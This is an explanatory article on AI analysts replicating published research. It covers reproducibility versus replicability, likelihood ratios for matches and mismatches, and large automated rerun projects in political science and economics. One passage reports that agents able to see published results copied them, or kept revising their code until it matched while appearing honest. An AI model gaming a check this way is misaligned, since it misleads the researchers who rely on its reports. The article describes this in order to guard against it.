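# When an AI system replicates a published result: what the match shows about the original finding, and how to measure AI analysts' errors

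## What it means to replicate a published result

Replication is the attempt to obtain a published research result again, as a check on it. Researchers in most quantitative fields endorse replication but do little of it, because it is slow and journals prefer new ideas. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on checks of 110 economics and political science papers, in which the average team worked on its paper for 13 days. Interest in replication rose sharply after 2015, when a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 35 of the repeats found one in the same direction, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023).

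AI has since lowered the cost of checking a published result. An AI analyst is a language-model agent that reads material, writes and runs analysis code, and reports results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that an elaborate check takes some hours of agent time and costs tens of dollars per paper. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies one set of steps to 324 papers. Automated replication is any attempt by an AI analyst to obtain a published result again, whatever data it uses. One AI analyst may run the original program on the original data file while another gathers new data from a different country, and both may report that the result "replicated" even though they tested quite different things.

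### What lies behind a published figure

A published result, such as a line on a chart, comes after many steps of work. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) gave 146 research teams a typical task: estimate how much DACA, the American programme that protects from deportation many people who arrived illegally as children, raised their chance of working full-time. Each team started with raw answers to a large census survey. It had to clean the data, decide what to do with missing answers, choose a sample (which years, which ages, whom to compare with whom), and work out from the survey who was eligible and what counted as full-time. It then had to choose a statistical model and its options.

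Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. When the teams were left mostly to themselves, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points, and the middle half of their sample sizes spanned 295,187 people. When the organisers prescribed whom to compare, the span of the estimates rose to 4.0 points, largely because some teams did not follow the prescription. When the organisers handed out a cleaned dataset, the sample sizes agreed almost exactly and the span of the estimates fell to 2.4 points. This suggests that data cleaning was a big source of disagreement, although the fall in the variance of the estimates could have been due to chance. In an earlier and much smaller exercise, *The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics* (Huntington-Klein and colleagues, 2021) had seven people replicate each of two published results, and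 no two of them reported the same sample size. A published article would probably never mention many of the decisions they made. Peng and Leek (2015), in *P-values are Just the Tip of the Iceberg*, had argued more generally that decisions early in an analysis usually matter more than the test at the end, which gets most of the scrutiny.

Four terms describe the model's output. A coefficient is the model's estimate of how much the outcome differs, on average, when one variable differs by one unit and the model's other variables stay the same. Its standard error estimates how much the coefficient would typically vary from one random sample to the next. A coefficient is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the true effect were zero. A 95% confidence interval is a range, roughly the coefficient plus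 or minus two standard errors, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A coefficient of 3 points with a standard error of 1 therefore has an interval of about 1 to 5, and it is significant because that interval excludes zero.

The standard error, the test and the interval account for sampling error but take the analysis as given, so they leave out the spread that the 146 teams produced from a single source of data. To show that spread, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. It estimates a claim under every combination of defensible analysis choices and reports all the results. Five choices with three options each already make 243 analyses, and a reader can see whether the claim survives in 240 of them or in 40. The result depends heavily on which choices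 count as defensible. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes Auspurg's criticism that a multiverse by Ganslmeier and Vlandas overstated uncertainty because most of its combinations were inferior. Somebody who dislikes a result can obscure it by adding bad alternatives. The 324-paper finance project guards against one version of this problem by having an agent fix the grid of alternatives before any agent estimates one, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

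### Same data or new data

Dreber and Johannesson sort all these checks by whether they use the original data. A check that uses the original data tests reproducibility, while one that uses new data tests replicability. They divide these two categories into five types, which correspond to the plainer names in the table.

| Attempt | What the analyst does | Type in Dreber and Johannesson |
|---|---|---|
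| Rerun | Executes the authors' own code on the authors' own data | Computational reproducibility |
| Rebuild | Writes new code from the paper's description, without the authors' code | Recreate reproducibility |
| Alternative analyses | Makes other reasonable choices on the same data, up to a full multiverse | Robustness reproducibility |
| Extension | Repeats the analysis on a sample that keeps the old data and adds later years or more places | None of its own |
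| New-data replication | Tests the same claim on data that share no observations with the original | Direct replicability (same design and analysis) or conceptual replicability (a different design or analysis) |

The fit is not perfect, because Recreate reproducibility also covers analysts who have the authors' code but not their dataset, and the framework divides new data by whether they come from the same population, a similar one or a different one. Not everyone uses the words this way, either. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the nonprofit Center for Open Science acknowledged that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" had collected new data, which most researchers would call replication.

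The kind of error each attempt can catch matters more than its label. A rerun can turn up a missing file or a number copied wrongly into a table, but if the original code counts some people twice, the rerun will too. A rebuild may expose that mistake if the paper describes the analysis fully enough to follow. Alternative analyses show whether a result depends on one analytical choice, but they cannot correct an unrepresentative sample. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, point out that a direct replication with new data avoids the biases of the original sample but keeps those of the original analysis. A conceptual replication may avoid both, but its quality is harder to judge because the new design might be a poor test of the old claim.

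Success at one kind of check is therefore weak evidence of success at another, and the largest project to date supports this. SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers, sampled social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of the papers tested for reproduction reproduced at least approximately, while 49% of those tested for replication held up in new data. These were different sets of papers, so the gap between the percentages proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from combining results across the programme, which showed that the various measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related.

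Extensions fall between the two halves of the framework, and they are easy to overrate. Suppose a study covers the 20 years from 1990 to 2009 and finds an effect of 3.0 with a standard error of 1.0. An analyst adds 2010 to 2013, and the estimate for those four years is exactly zero. If every year carries equal weight, the estimate for the whole period is (20 × 3.0 + 4 × 0) / 24 = 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.9, which is still clearly significant. Saying that "the effect holds through 2013" would describe the pooled sample fairly but mislead readers about the new years. Reporting the new years separately is more honest but may not be conclusive, because their standard error would be about 2.2, too large to distinguish an effect of 3.0 from zero.

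Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which reports the replications they ran for SCORE. They excluded 27 "hybrid" replications from their main results because these added new data to the original data, so the replication evidence was not independent of the original evidence.

A replication also needs a match criterion, the rule for what counts as getting the same result. Analysts may or may not fix it in advance. It could require a significant effect in the same direction, an estimate inside the original confidence interval, or a number that agrees to the second decimal place. A replication rate is close to meaningless without its match criterion. When Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria to their replications, the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, partly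 because not every criterion suited every paper, but also because the criteria set different requirements.

### The pattern and the finding

In a hypothetical example, a town cuts its bus fares in January 2018. Monthly trips had been steady at 100,000, and they rise to 130,000 by the end of 2019. Two analysts draw the same line chart from the ticket records. One concludes that cheaper fares raised ridership by 30%. The other points out that a hospital opened beside the bus terminus in the same month, and thinks the fare cut had almost no effect.

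The line is the pattern, which is the regularity in the data that a figure or table displays, such as a trend, a gap or a coefficient. The analysts disagree about the finding, which is the claim about the world that somebody draws from the pattern, such as a cause, a size or a scope. A rerun or a careful rebuild can't settle their dispute, because both give the same line. An extension to 2021 may well show ridership staying high, which would be consistent with both explanations as long as the hospital stays open. Data from another town would help only if that town either cut its fares or gained a hospital, but not both.

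A regression coefficient is part of the pattern, not the finding, because it can be stable to three decimals across every dataset anyone tries and still measure the wrong thing. Tyner and colleagues say of their own successful replications that an original study and its replication can share a confounder (a hidden common influence, like the hospital) or a faulty measure, and so agree on a result that is misinterpreted in both. How much the finding goes beyond the pattern depends on what the authors claimed. If they had claimed only that bus trips rose by 30% in this town over these two years, confirming the increase would confirm nearly everything they said.

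### How an AI analyst works through a paper

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for rebuilding published results. A language model reads the paper and writes out its methods, including the question, setting, data sources, filters and regression formulas. It also copies the layout of each results table, and the system blanks out the numbers. Another model call selects the data files, in the least processed form the authors supplied. A separate agent receives only these materials, explores the data and writes one program per table to fill in the blanks. The system then compares each filled table with the published one, cell by cell. A number within 2% of the original gets an A, and one with the wrong sign gets an E. Finally, another agent examines the original and new code and tries to explain each discrepancy.

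The blanking is meant to prevent leakage, which occurs when the published answer reaches the AI analyst by any route before it computes its own. In early versions of the system, agents that could see the results often copied them. Leakage can also have subtler effects. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes how agents of this kind work in a loop, in which they plan, run code, inspect the intermediate results and revise. An agent that can see the published number can keep revising until its own result matches, and the final code will look like an honest analysis.

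Other attempts change parts of the routine. In a rerun, the code already exists, and much of the work may be installing missing packages and fixing broken file paths. In an extension or a new-data replication, the AI analyst may have to find the data itself, and it may mistakenly pick a series that resembles the original but measures something slightly different.

Kohler and colleagues trace differences between the original and replicated numbers to one of four causes. Data may be missing, the paper may misdescribe the authors' code, the model that extracted the methods may have extracted them incorrectly, or the agent may have departed from the methods it received. The first two are human errors and the last two are AI errors, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which one occurred. If the replication uses new data, the results may also differ by chance or because the effect varies between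 places or periods. Matching results are ambiguous too, because the original and the replication may share a mistake, and even a perfect match on the pattern can leave open whether the finding is true.

Evidence on automated replication has to establish three things: what a match shows about the original claim, what a mismatch shows, and how often the AI analyst is itself wrong. The analyst's errors can easily account for many of the failures it reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers fail to reproduce. An AI analyst that flags all 100, but also wrongly flags one in ten of the 900 sound papers, will report 190 failures, 90 of them due to its own mistakes.

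## How much a match should change belief in a finding

A match supports a finding to the degree that the match was likelier if the finding is true than if it is false. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(match if the finding is true) / P(match if the finding is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the match was equally likely either way, so it is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule converts the ratio into a change of belief. The rule uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

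odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

A reader who gives a finding a 50% chance starts with odds of 1. A match with a ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10, which is a probability of 10/11, or 91%. A match with a ratio of 1.3 raises the probability only to 57%.

The ratio for a mismatch is the probability that a true finding fails to match, divided by the same probability for a false one. If a true finding matches 90% of the time and a false one 60%, the ratio is 1.5 for a match and 10/40, or 0.25, for a mismatch. A mismatch can therefore be fairly strong evidence against a finding even when a match would be only weak evidence for it.

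Holzmeister and colleagues quote an estimate by Dreber and coauthors for the large psychology project of 2015. A successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. Success multiplied the odds by nearly 40, and failure divided them by about 20. A test would produce ratios of that size if it detected true effects 95% of the time (its power) and gave a false positive in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time. The real power was probably lower, because significant original estimates tend to exceed the true effects and the project's planners did not fully allow for this when they chose their sample sizes. With 60% power, a success would still raise the probability from 56% to 97%, but a failure would lower it only to 34%.

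Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define replication in nearly these terms. They call a study a replication if a result that agrees with the earlier claim would raise confidence in it and a result that disagrees would lower confidence. They reject the common idea that replication means repeating a study's procedure. They also complain that many so-called conceptual replications meet only half of this definition, because researchers count a success as support for the claim but treat a failure as showing, at most, a limit to its scope. That is inconsistent with probability theory. If a match is more likely when the claim is true, a mismatch is more likely when the claim is false, so a failure must lower confidence in the claim, though perhaps by very little.

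A successful rerun has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the finding, because code that once produced a table will usually produce it again, whether or not the authors interpreted the table correctly. Suppose that 90% of papers with true findings rerun successfully and so do 85% of papers with false ones, because careless authors are slightly more likely both to report false findings and to share code that fails. The ratio is then 1.06, so a successful rerun should raise a reader's belief in the finding from 50% to about 51%. A successful rebuild may be slightly stronger evidence, because rebuilding can also expose programming mistakes, but it still relies on the data that suggested the finding.

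The same rerun can be strong evidence for a narrower claim, that the printed numbers came from this code and these data. If someone mistyped a coefficient or made up a table without running the code, the code would almost never return the printed value. If it did so 1% of the time, compared with 90% for a table copied accurately from the code's output, the match would have a likelihood ratio of 90. The match would not be evidence against invented data, though, because working code will also reproduce a table computed from invented data.

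It is harder to say how much a *failed* rerun should count against a finding. Holzmeister and colleagues note that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether such failures are associated with exaggerated effects or are random error.

### Adding five years to a twenty-year study

When an analyst extends a study with new years of data, the pooled estimate can stay significant even if the new years show no effect. The likelihood ratio measures how little such a match should change belief in the finding. Suppose a study of 20 years reports an effect with t = 2.5. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and an effect is usually called significant at the 5% level if t is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. An analyst adds five years, runs the regression on all 25, and reports that the effect is still significant.

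In units of the original standard error, the original estimate is 2.5 and its standard error is 1.

1. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of years. The five new years alone have a standard error of √(20/5) = 2, and all 25 years together have one of √(20/25) = 0.894.
2. Call the estimate from the new years x. If every year carries equal weight, the pooled estimate is (20 × 2.5 + 5x) / 25 = 2 + 0.2x.
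3. The pooled estimate is significant if 2 + 0.2x exceeds 1.96 × 0.894 = 1.753, which happens whenever x is greater than −1.23.

That threshold is below zero, so the new years could point moderately in the wrong direction and the pooled effect would remain significant.

If the effect is absent in the new years, x is normally distributed around 0 with a standard error of 2. The threshold is then 0.62 standard errors below 0, and x has a 73% chance of exceeding it. If the effect persists at 2.5, the threshold is 1.87 standard errors below 2.5, and the chance rises to 97%. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.73, or about 1.3.

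The analyst could instead test the five new years alone. The result is significant in the original direction if x exceeds 1.96 × 2 = 3.92. With no effect, this happens 2.5% of the time. With an effect of 2.5, the threshold is 0.71 standard errors above the centre, so it happens 24% of the time, nearly 10 times as often. A reader who initially gave the finding a 50% chance of being true would move to 57% after the pooled match, but to 91% after a significant result in the new years alone.

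Unlike a match, a failure to replicate is stronger evidence when it comes from the pooled sample than when it comes from the new years alone. The pooled result loses significance 27% of the time if the effect is absent and 3% of the time if it persists, a ratio of nearly 9 to 1 against persistence. The new years alone are not significant 97.5% of the time without an effect and 76% of the time with one, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. Concluding that an effect has vanished because the last five years alone are not significant is as bad a mistake as concluding that it has survived because the pooled sample is significant.

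These figures assume that each year is equally informative, that errors in different years are independent and roughly normal, that the analyst settled on the regression before seeing the new data, and that the effect in the new years is either exactly 2.5 or exactly zero. The calculation takes the original 2.5 as given, so it applies whether "absent" means that a real effect ended or that there never was one.

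The assumed effect is probably too large. Holzmeister and colleagues put the average effect in large replication projects at about half the original estimate. If the true effect here is 1.25, the new years alone give a significant result only 9% of the time, and the ratio for that result drops from nearly 10 to less than 4. The pooled ratio falls to 1.2.

Five years of data are too few. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend that a replication have 90% power to detect between half and two-thirds of the original effect, which for this study would take between 75 and 135 new years of data. Data from other places might make up the shortfall, but waiting for more years is rarely an option, especially for a subject such as voting by mail, where each decade adds only a few elections.

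### Loose and strict match criteria

There are many possible criteria for a match besides significance in the pooled sample or in the new years. The table applies five criteria to the same five new years and compares the case where the effect persists at 2.5 with the case where there is no effect.

| Match criterion | Chance of a match if the effect persists | Chance of a match if it is absent | Ratio after a match | Ratio after a mismatch |
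|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate is significant | 97% | 73% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| New 95% interval contains the original estimate | 95% | 76% | 1.2 | 0.21 |
| New estimate has the same sign | 89% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| New estimate lies inside the original 95% interval | 67% | 38% | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| New estimate is significant by itself | 24% | 2.5% | 9.6 | 0.78 |

A loose criterion weakens the evidence because false findings satisfy it too. Checking whether the new interval contains the original estimate is an especially poor test when the new data are noisy, because noise widens the interval and lets false findings pass more easily. An analyst who collected almost no data would "confirm" about 95% of all findings, true or false. Choosing the criterion after seeing the results also loosens it. If there were no effect at all, the five new years would satisfy at least one of these criteria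 76% of the time.

Researchers also disagree about what a criterion should measure. Protzko and colleagues had presented 16 effects as unusually replicable because the studies used large samples, preregistration (filing the analysis plan in advance) and similar precautions. According to the blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the team counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, regardless of whether it was consistent with the original study. By that rule, a replication fails if both studies find no significant effect, even though they agree, and succeeds if it finds a tenth of the original effect in a large enough sample.

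The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim earns support only by passing a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. The pooled test is not severe, because it would expose an absent effect only 27% of the time. The test on the new years alone would do so 97.5% of the time. Severity alone is not enough for choosing a test, however, because a true effect would also fail this severe test about three times in four. A likelihood ratio takes both probabilities into account. Mayo's approach needs no starting probability, which suits readers who distrust a figure like 50%, but it also does not give them a final probability.

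All five criteria lose information because they reduce an estimate to a yes or a no. Verhagen and Wagenmakers avoided this in *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (2014). Their replication Bayes factor compares the hypothesis of a sceptic, who holds that the effect is zero, with that of a proponent, who expects roughly the effect the original study found, with as much uncertainty as that study warrants. The factor is the probability of the new data under the proponent's hypothesis divided by their probability under the sceptic's. Etz (2015) asks whether the replication fits the original result better than it fits no effect, and by how much.

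In the five-year example, the sceptic expects x to be near 0, with a variance of 2² = 4. The proponent, relying on the original study alone, expects x to be near 2.5, with a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 because the original estimate was uncertain too. If the new years repeat the original estimate of 2.5 exactly, the factor is 2.0, so even a perfect match should only double the odds. An estimate of zero gives a factor of 0.48, which roughly halves them. With 20 new years instead of five, a perfect match would give a factor of 16.

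Etz stresses that there is no single Bayesian answer, because the result depends on which hypotheses one compares. *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) replaces the sceptic who insists the effect is exactly zero with one whose beliefs are concentrated around zero tightly enough to make the original result unconvincing. The replication succeeds if the new data favour the proponent over this sceptic. Both versions compare beliefs about the size of a coefficient, and neither allows for the possibility that the coefficient is real and stable but has a different cause from the one claimed.

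### Errors that a replication inherits

In the example of the bus fares and the hospital, later ticket records fit both explanations equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 no matter how many years of records the analyst adds.

A reader usually doesn't know whether a confounder is affecting the result. Suppose the reader gives a finding a 50% chance of being true, a 25% chance of being a fluke, and a 25% chance of coming from a confounder that will also affect the new data. The five new years of data give a significant result 24% of the time if the finding is true or the confounder is responsible, and 2.5% of the time if the original was a fluke. The two ways of being false are equally likely, so a false finding gives a significant result 13% of the time on average. A significant result is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the finding is true as if it is false, compared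 with nearly 10 times when a fluke was the only alternative.

Bigger samples barely help when a replication shares the original's bias. If shared bias makes up a share *w* of the probability that the finding is false, a false finding matches at least *w* times as often as a true one, so a match can multiply the odds that the finding is true by at most 1/*w*. Here *w* is one half, so the limit is 2. The same limit applies to the combined result of any number of replications with the same flaw. Even if they ruled out a fluke entirely, the remaining possibilities would be a true finding, at 50%, and shared bias, at 25%, which gives a 67% probability that the finding is true.

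A faulty measure has the same effect. If a school test rewards fast reading more than understanding, a programme that trains children to read fast will raise scores in every school that uses the test. Holzmeister and colleagues favour more conceptual replications for this kind of reason. They also favour "multiverse replications", which run a set of reasonable analyses on an independent sample. These would reduce the risk that one odd analytical choice produced the result. But if none of the analyses adjusts for the hospital, all of them will attribute its effect to the fare cut.

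In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, Feest (2019) argues against direct replication in general, on the grounds that it can at best rule out random error. It cannot address systematic error, which arises when researchers credit an effect to the wrong feature of their experiment. Feest's main example is the supposed "Mozart effect", that listening to Mozart makes people perform better on intelligence tests. If an experiment uses a fast piece in a major key, the cause might be Mozart, the tempo or the key, and playing the same piece to new listeners cannot show which.

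Feest does not think conceptual replication solves the problem either. A researcher might try a different piece by Mozart and a different test of reasoning. But treating this as a second test of the same effect assumes that both experiments capture the same thing, which is the point in doubt. Agreement between the results might suggest afterwards that they did, but the researcher can't assume it beforehand.

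The argument about systematic error is right, but whether replication is overrated depends on how common flukes are. Nosek and Errington cite six replication efforts in which only 90 of 190 claims replicated. A bias shared by the original and the replication would have produced successes, so it cannot explain the 100 failures. Many of the claims that failed were presumably flukes or exaggerations, and direct replication was a good way to find them. Feest was also writing about psychological experiments, where random assignment removes many confounders. The objection applies more strongly to studies that observe policies or economies over time, which are the ones an AI analyst can most easily extend.

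Smooth trends are especially hazardous in such studies. Suppose a country's coffee imports and its number of lawyers both rise steadily for 20 years. A regression of one on the other will give a strong coefficient, and five more years of data will very likely agree, because series that have risen smoothly for that long tend to keep rising for a while. The new years therefore add little evidence. The earlier calculation did not account for this because it assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that half of the chance error behind the original 2.5 carries over into the new years. With no effect at all, x will then centre on 1.25, and it will be significant 9% of the time instead of 2.5%. The ratio for a significant result in the new years falls from nearly 10 to 2.6.

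A better check is to look for a pattern that the trend alone would not produce. The analyst could test whether coffee imports jump in the years when the number of lawyers jumps, or compare places where the supposed cause arrived at different times.

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, explain why this kind of check is worth more than another match by distinguishing data from phenomena. Repeated thermometer readings of melting lead are data, and they vary slightly with the thermometer, the observer and the purity of the sample. Lead's melting point of about 327°C is a phenomenon, a stable fact that researchers infer from the scattered readings. In these terms, a pattern summarises data, while a finding usually claims a phenomenon or a cause behind one. Bogen and Woodward expect a real phenomenon to show up through a variety of procedures, and they suspect an artifact when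 something appears in only one specialised body of data.

Their most detailed case comes from particle physics. In 1973 physicists at CERN were looking for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction that a new theory predicted. They took about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, and roughly 100 seemed to show the interaction, but stray neutrons could leave tracks that looked the same. Taking another 290,000 photographs would have produced another batch of candidates, with the same share caused by neutrons.

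The physicists estimated how many neutrons there could be and looked at where the candidate events occurred. Neutrons should have struck mostly near the walls of the chamber, but the candidates appeared throughout most of it. This was persuasive because the two explanations predicted different locations. A separate American experiment also found neutral currents, using electronic detectors that produced quite different data. Bogen and Woodward accordingly list replicability and the control of confounders as separate considerations in judging whether data are reliable.

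Their account leaves open how different two procedures have to be. Two datasets may have different names and publishers but draw on the same government survey. Researchers can also be too similar. Fitelson, in *What is a Replication?* (2026), recalls the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's warning about "correlated replicators", researchers who get similar results because they share training, theories or habits. AI analysts that run on the same language model may share much more than that.

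### When a mismatch counts against the original

Failed replications are also hard to interpret, in their case because the world may have changed between the two studies. In *The Meaning of Failed Replications*, Clemens (2015) therefore counts a follow-up as a replication only if its estimate should differ from the original by chance alone. Both estimates must come from the same sampling distribution, which is the spread of estimates that repeated samples would produce. If they then disagree, one of the studies must contain a fluke, a mistake or fraud.

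Clemens calls everything else a robustness test, including analyses with new control variables, new countries and, in most cases, new years. The effect in city B may differ from the effect in city A even if both were measured well. Of 34 prominent critiques in economics and political science, Clemens classifies only 35% as replications.

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on whether a true effect could have disappeared since the original study. If a true effect must also be present in the new data, a test with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate gives a mismatch 10% of the time when the finding is true and 97.5% of the time when it is false, so a mismatch counts nearly 10 to 1 against the finding. If there is a 40% chance that a true effect has since disappeared, a mismatch happens 45% of the time when the original finding is true, and it counts only about 2 to 1 against it.

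Clemens also worries about incentives. If a failure under any altered regression counts as a failed replication, "a person with a computer and sufficient determination" can make any study fail. With AI analysts, trying many regressions takes little determination, so the worry is more serious now than it was in 2015.

In this scheme, a study of a later period can count as a replication if conditions have hardly changed. Clemens imagines researchers repeating an experiment in the same African district 15 years later. If the experiment tested free mobile phones, the repeat would probably be an extension, because phone use in Africa was changing fast. If it tested a vitamin supplement, the repeat might be a replication, provided that the researchers could show that the factors shaping the supplement's effect change very slowly. This rule is sensible for interpreting a mismatch, which is most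 damaging to the original finding when the two periods are comparable. But in observational studies, the slow-changing confounders that make the periods comparable also carry any bias from the first into the second, so a match can be least informative under those conditions.

The philosopher of science Edouard Machery takes a related approach, which he calls the resampling account. As Fitelson summarises it, each component of an experiment is either fixed, like the treatment, or random, like the participants drawn from a population. A replication keeps the fixed components and draws some of the random ones again. A successful replication confirms that the original result was not an outlier produced by random sampling.

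This account works well for a drug trial with new patients. How to apply it to a time series is much less clear, because nobody drew the original 20 years at random from a larger population of years, and the next five are not a second draw. Critics also raise more general objections. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that the account is too restrictive about what researchers may generalise from a replication and mistaken about how random sampling bears on generalising. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication, which Machery had hoped to make unnecessary.

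Nosek and Errington think nobody can settle in advance, for all cases, which differences matter. Their example is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which suggested that nerves signal to the heart by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat it failed, including some by Loewi. Researchers eventually realised that the season was crucial, because the effect is far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs than in the winter frogs Loewi had first used. The studies that had looked like failed replications had tested something else.

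People can invent a reason to dismiss any failed replication they dislike. Nosek and Errington therefore want researchers to commit beforehand to taking either outcome seriously, though they admit that some faults in a procedure come to light only afterwards. To make this commitment for an automated replication, the analyst could write down the match criterion, the probability of a match if the finding is true, and the probability if it is false. If a match is almost as likely when the finding is false as when it is true, the check is probably not worth running as a test of the finding.

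Even a clear failure to replicate is not always evidence that the original claim is false. Fitelson distinguishes evidence that rebuts a claim, by giving a reason to believe the opposite, from evidence that undercuts it, by removing a reason to believe it. In Fitelson's example, astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia thought they had detected a new kind of burst from space. Other observatories could not find it, and the source proved to be the microwave ovens at Parkes. The failures elsewhere showed that the Parkes signals were a poor reason to believe in such bursts, but not that no such bursts exist.

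Fitelson holds that failed replications generally undercut the original evidence rather than rebut the finding. That seems right for small or imprecise replications, but a precise enough failure can do both. Suppose new years of data for the 20-year study give an estimate of zero. The replication Bayes factor is about 2 to 1 against the effect if there are five new years, and about 27 to 1 against it if there are 80.

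## Rerunning the authors' code on the authors' data

A successful rerun provides almost no evidence that a finding is true. But reruns are the easiest checks for an AI analyst to do by the thousand, because they need no new data and few decisions about method.

### 384 political science papers

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a system that reruns whole papers and applied it to papers from three leading political science journals. From the 3,464 quantitative papers these journals published between 2010 and 2025, they sampled eight per journal per year, for a total of 384 papers with 3,382 statistical models.

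For each paper, the system searches the PDF for a link to the replication package, the bundle of data and code that authors deposit when they publish. It downloads the package, adapts the file paths, runs all the code and logs every regression coefficient. A model that can read images then copies the coefficients from the article's tables. The system rounds each computed coefficient to the number of decimals printed in the article and checks for an exact match. A paper counts as fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables has a match, and as largely reproducible if more than 80% do. Claude, a language model, only coordinates the work and interprets errors. Fixed programs do all the estimation, so the same version of the system should give the same numbers every time.

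Xu and Yang demonstrate the system on Miguel Rueda's 2017 study of polling station size and vote buying in Colombia. The system ran the study's 25 scripts and matched 31 of 35 coefficients. The other four depended on a survey file that Rueda's package did not include because a third party restricts access to it. Rueda's study therefore rates only as "largely reproducible", although every coefficient the system could check matched.

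Missing files were the main obstacle in the full sample too. Of the 384 papers, 109 had no public package and another 24 relied on restricted data. Of the remaining 251 papers, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible. After weighting the sample to reflect how many papers each journal published each year, Xu and Yang estimate that 67.2% of all the papers are fully reproducible.

The reproducibility rate in political science rose sharply when the journals changed their rules. In 2014, 27 journals in the field committed to requiring public data as part of the Data Access and Research Transparency initiative. Xu and Yang date the change to 2015 for two of the journals they studied and 2016 for the third. They estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the change and 79.8% after.

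Xu and Yang give particular credit to journals that run the code before publication instead of just requiring authors to deposit it, but their data support the deposit requirement more clearly. The *American Journal of Political Science* hired outside checkers in 2015 and has had the highest reproduction rate since, at 84.4%. The *Journal of Politics* reached 81.2% over the same years, even though it began checking code only around 2021. Some of the rise in reproduction rates may also come from old packages disappearing. When Xu and Yang went back to 67 papers from an earlier project, 12 of the packages were no longer online, so some old papers that fail today might have passed when they were new.

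Only 14 papers with usable files fell short of full reproduction. In their case notes, Xu and Yang attribute eight of these to the authors' packages, mostly because data were missing. They attribute four to the system, which could not, for example, work out how the authors had transformed the code's raw output into the printed figures. They describe only one case in which the code ran but produced coefficients different from the printed ones.

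### Repairs and omissions

Old packages often fail for trivial reasons, which the system tries to fix. Xu and Yang list ten papers that needed such repairs. Most often, the package lacked an add-on command that its code used in the statistics program Stata. In other cases the system replaced outdated syntax, corrected a column name that did not match the data, or ran the remaining scripts one by one because the main script called a missing file. Nine of the ten papers became fully reproducible. Without these repairs, the success rate would have been 228 of 251, or 91%. When the model encounters a new kind of failure, it proposes a fix, which a person reviews before it becomes a general rule.

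The system may try up to three rounds of fixes after it has compared its output with the article, so it could keep adjusting until the numbers match. This leakage would be serious in a rebuild, but it is less serious in a rerun because the authors' code still produces the estimates. Installing a missing command can hardly move a coefficient towards the published value. Renaming a column involves more guesswork, but a wrong guess is unlikely to reproduce a whole table.

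Accidental matches are a bigger worry. Suppose an article reports a coefficient of 0.03, and its package produces 500 coefficients spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. At least one of them will almost certainly round to 0.03 by chance. The system reduces this risk by matching tables to the commands that probably produced them and by using each computed coefficient only once. But people reviewed only the failures, so they could find false failures but not false matches.

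The system also does not check figures, descriptive tables or simulation results. It does not compare standard errors, because papers report them inconsistently and some depend on random numbers. This is a limitation, since a standard error that is too small can make a chance result look significant. The system also does not look for public data that the authors used but did not include, or handle analyses that need very long computations.

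### 4,452 economics packages

For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) collected all 4,452 available replication packages for articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals and had a language model try to reproduce the calculations. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

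That figure and the 94.4% success rate in political science measure different things. A discrepancy is a difference between what the workflow computes from a package and what the article or its online appendix reports. Xu and Yang checked only regression coefficients in the main text, whereas an economics article and its appendix can easily contain hundreds of other numbers. If each article has 500 numbers, and each number has an independent 0.3% chance of disagreeing, then 78% of articles will have at least one discrepancy even though 99.7% of the numbers agree.

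The reproduction rate is much higher when counted by claim. Human teams that checked 110 economics and political science articles could reproduce more than 85% of the published claims, according to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026).

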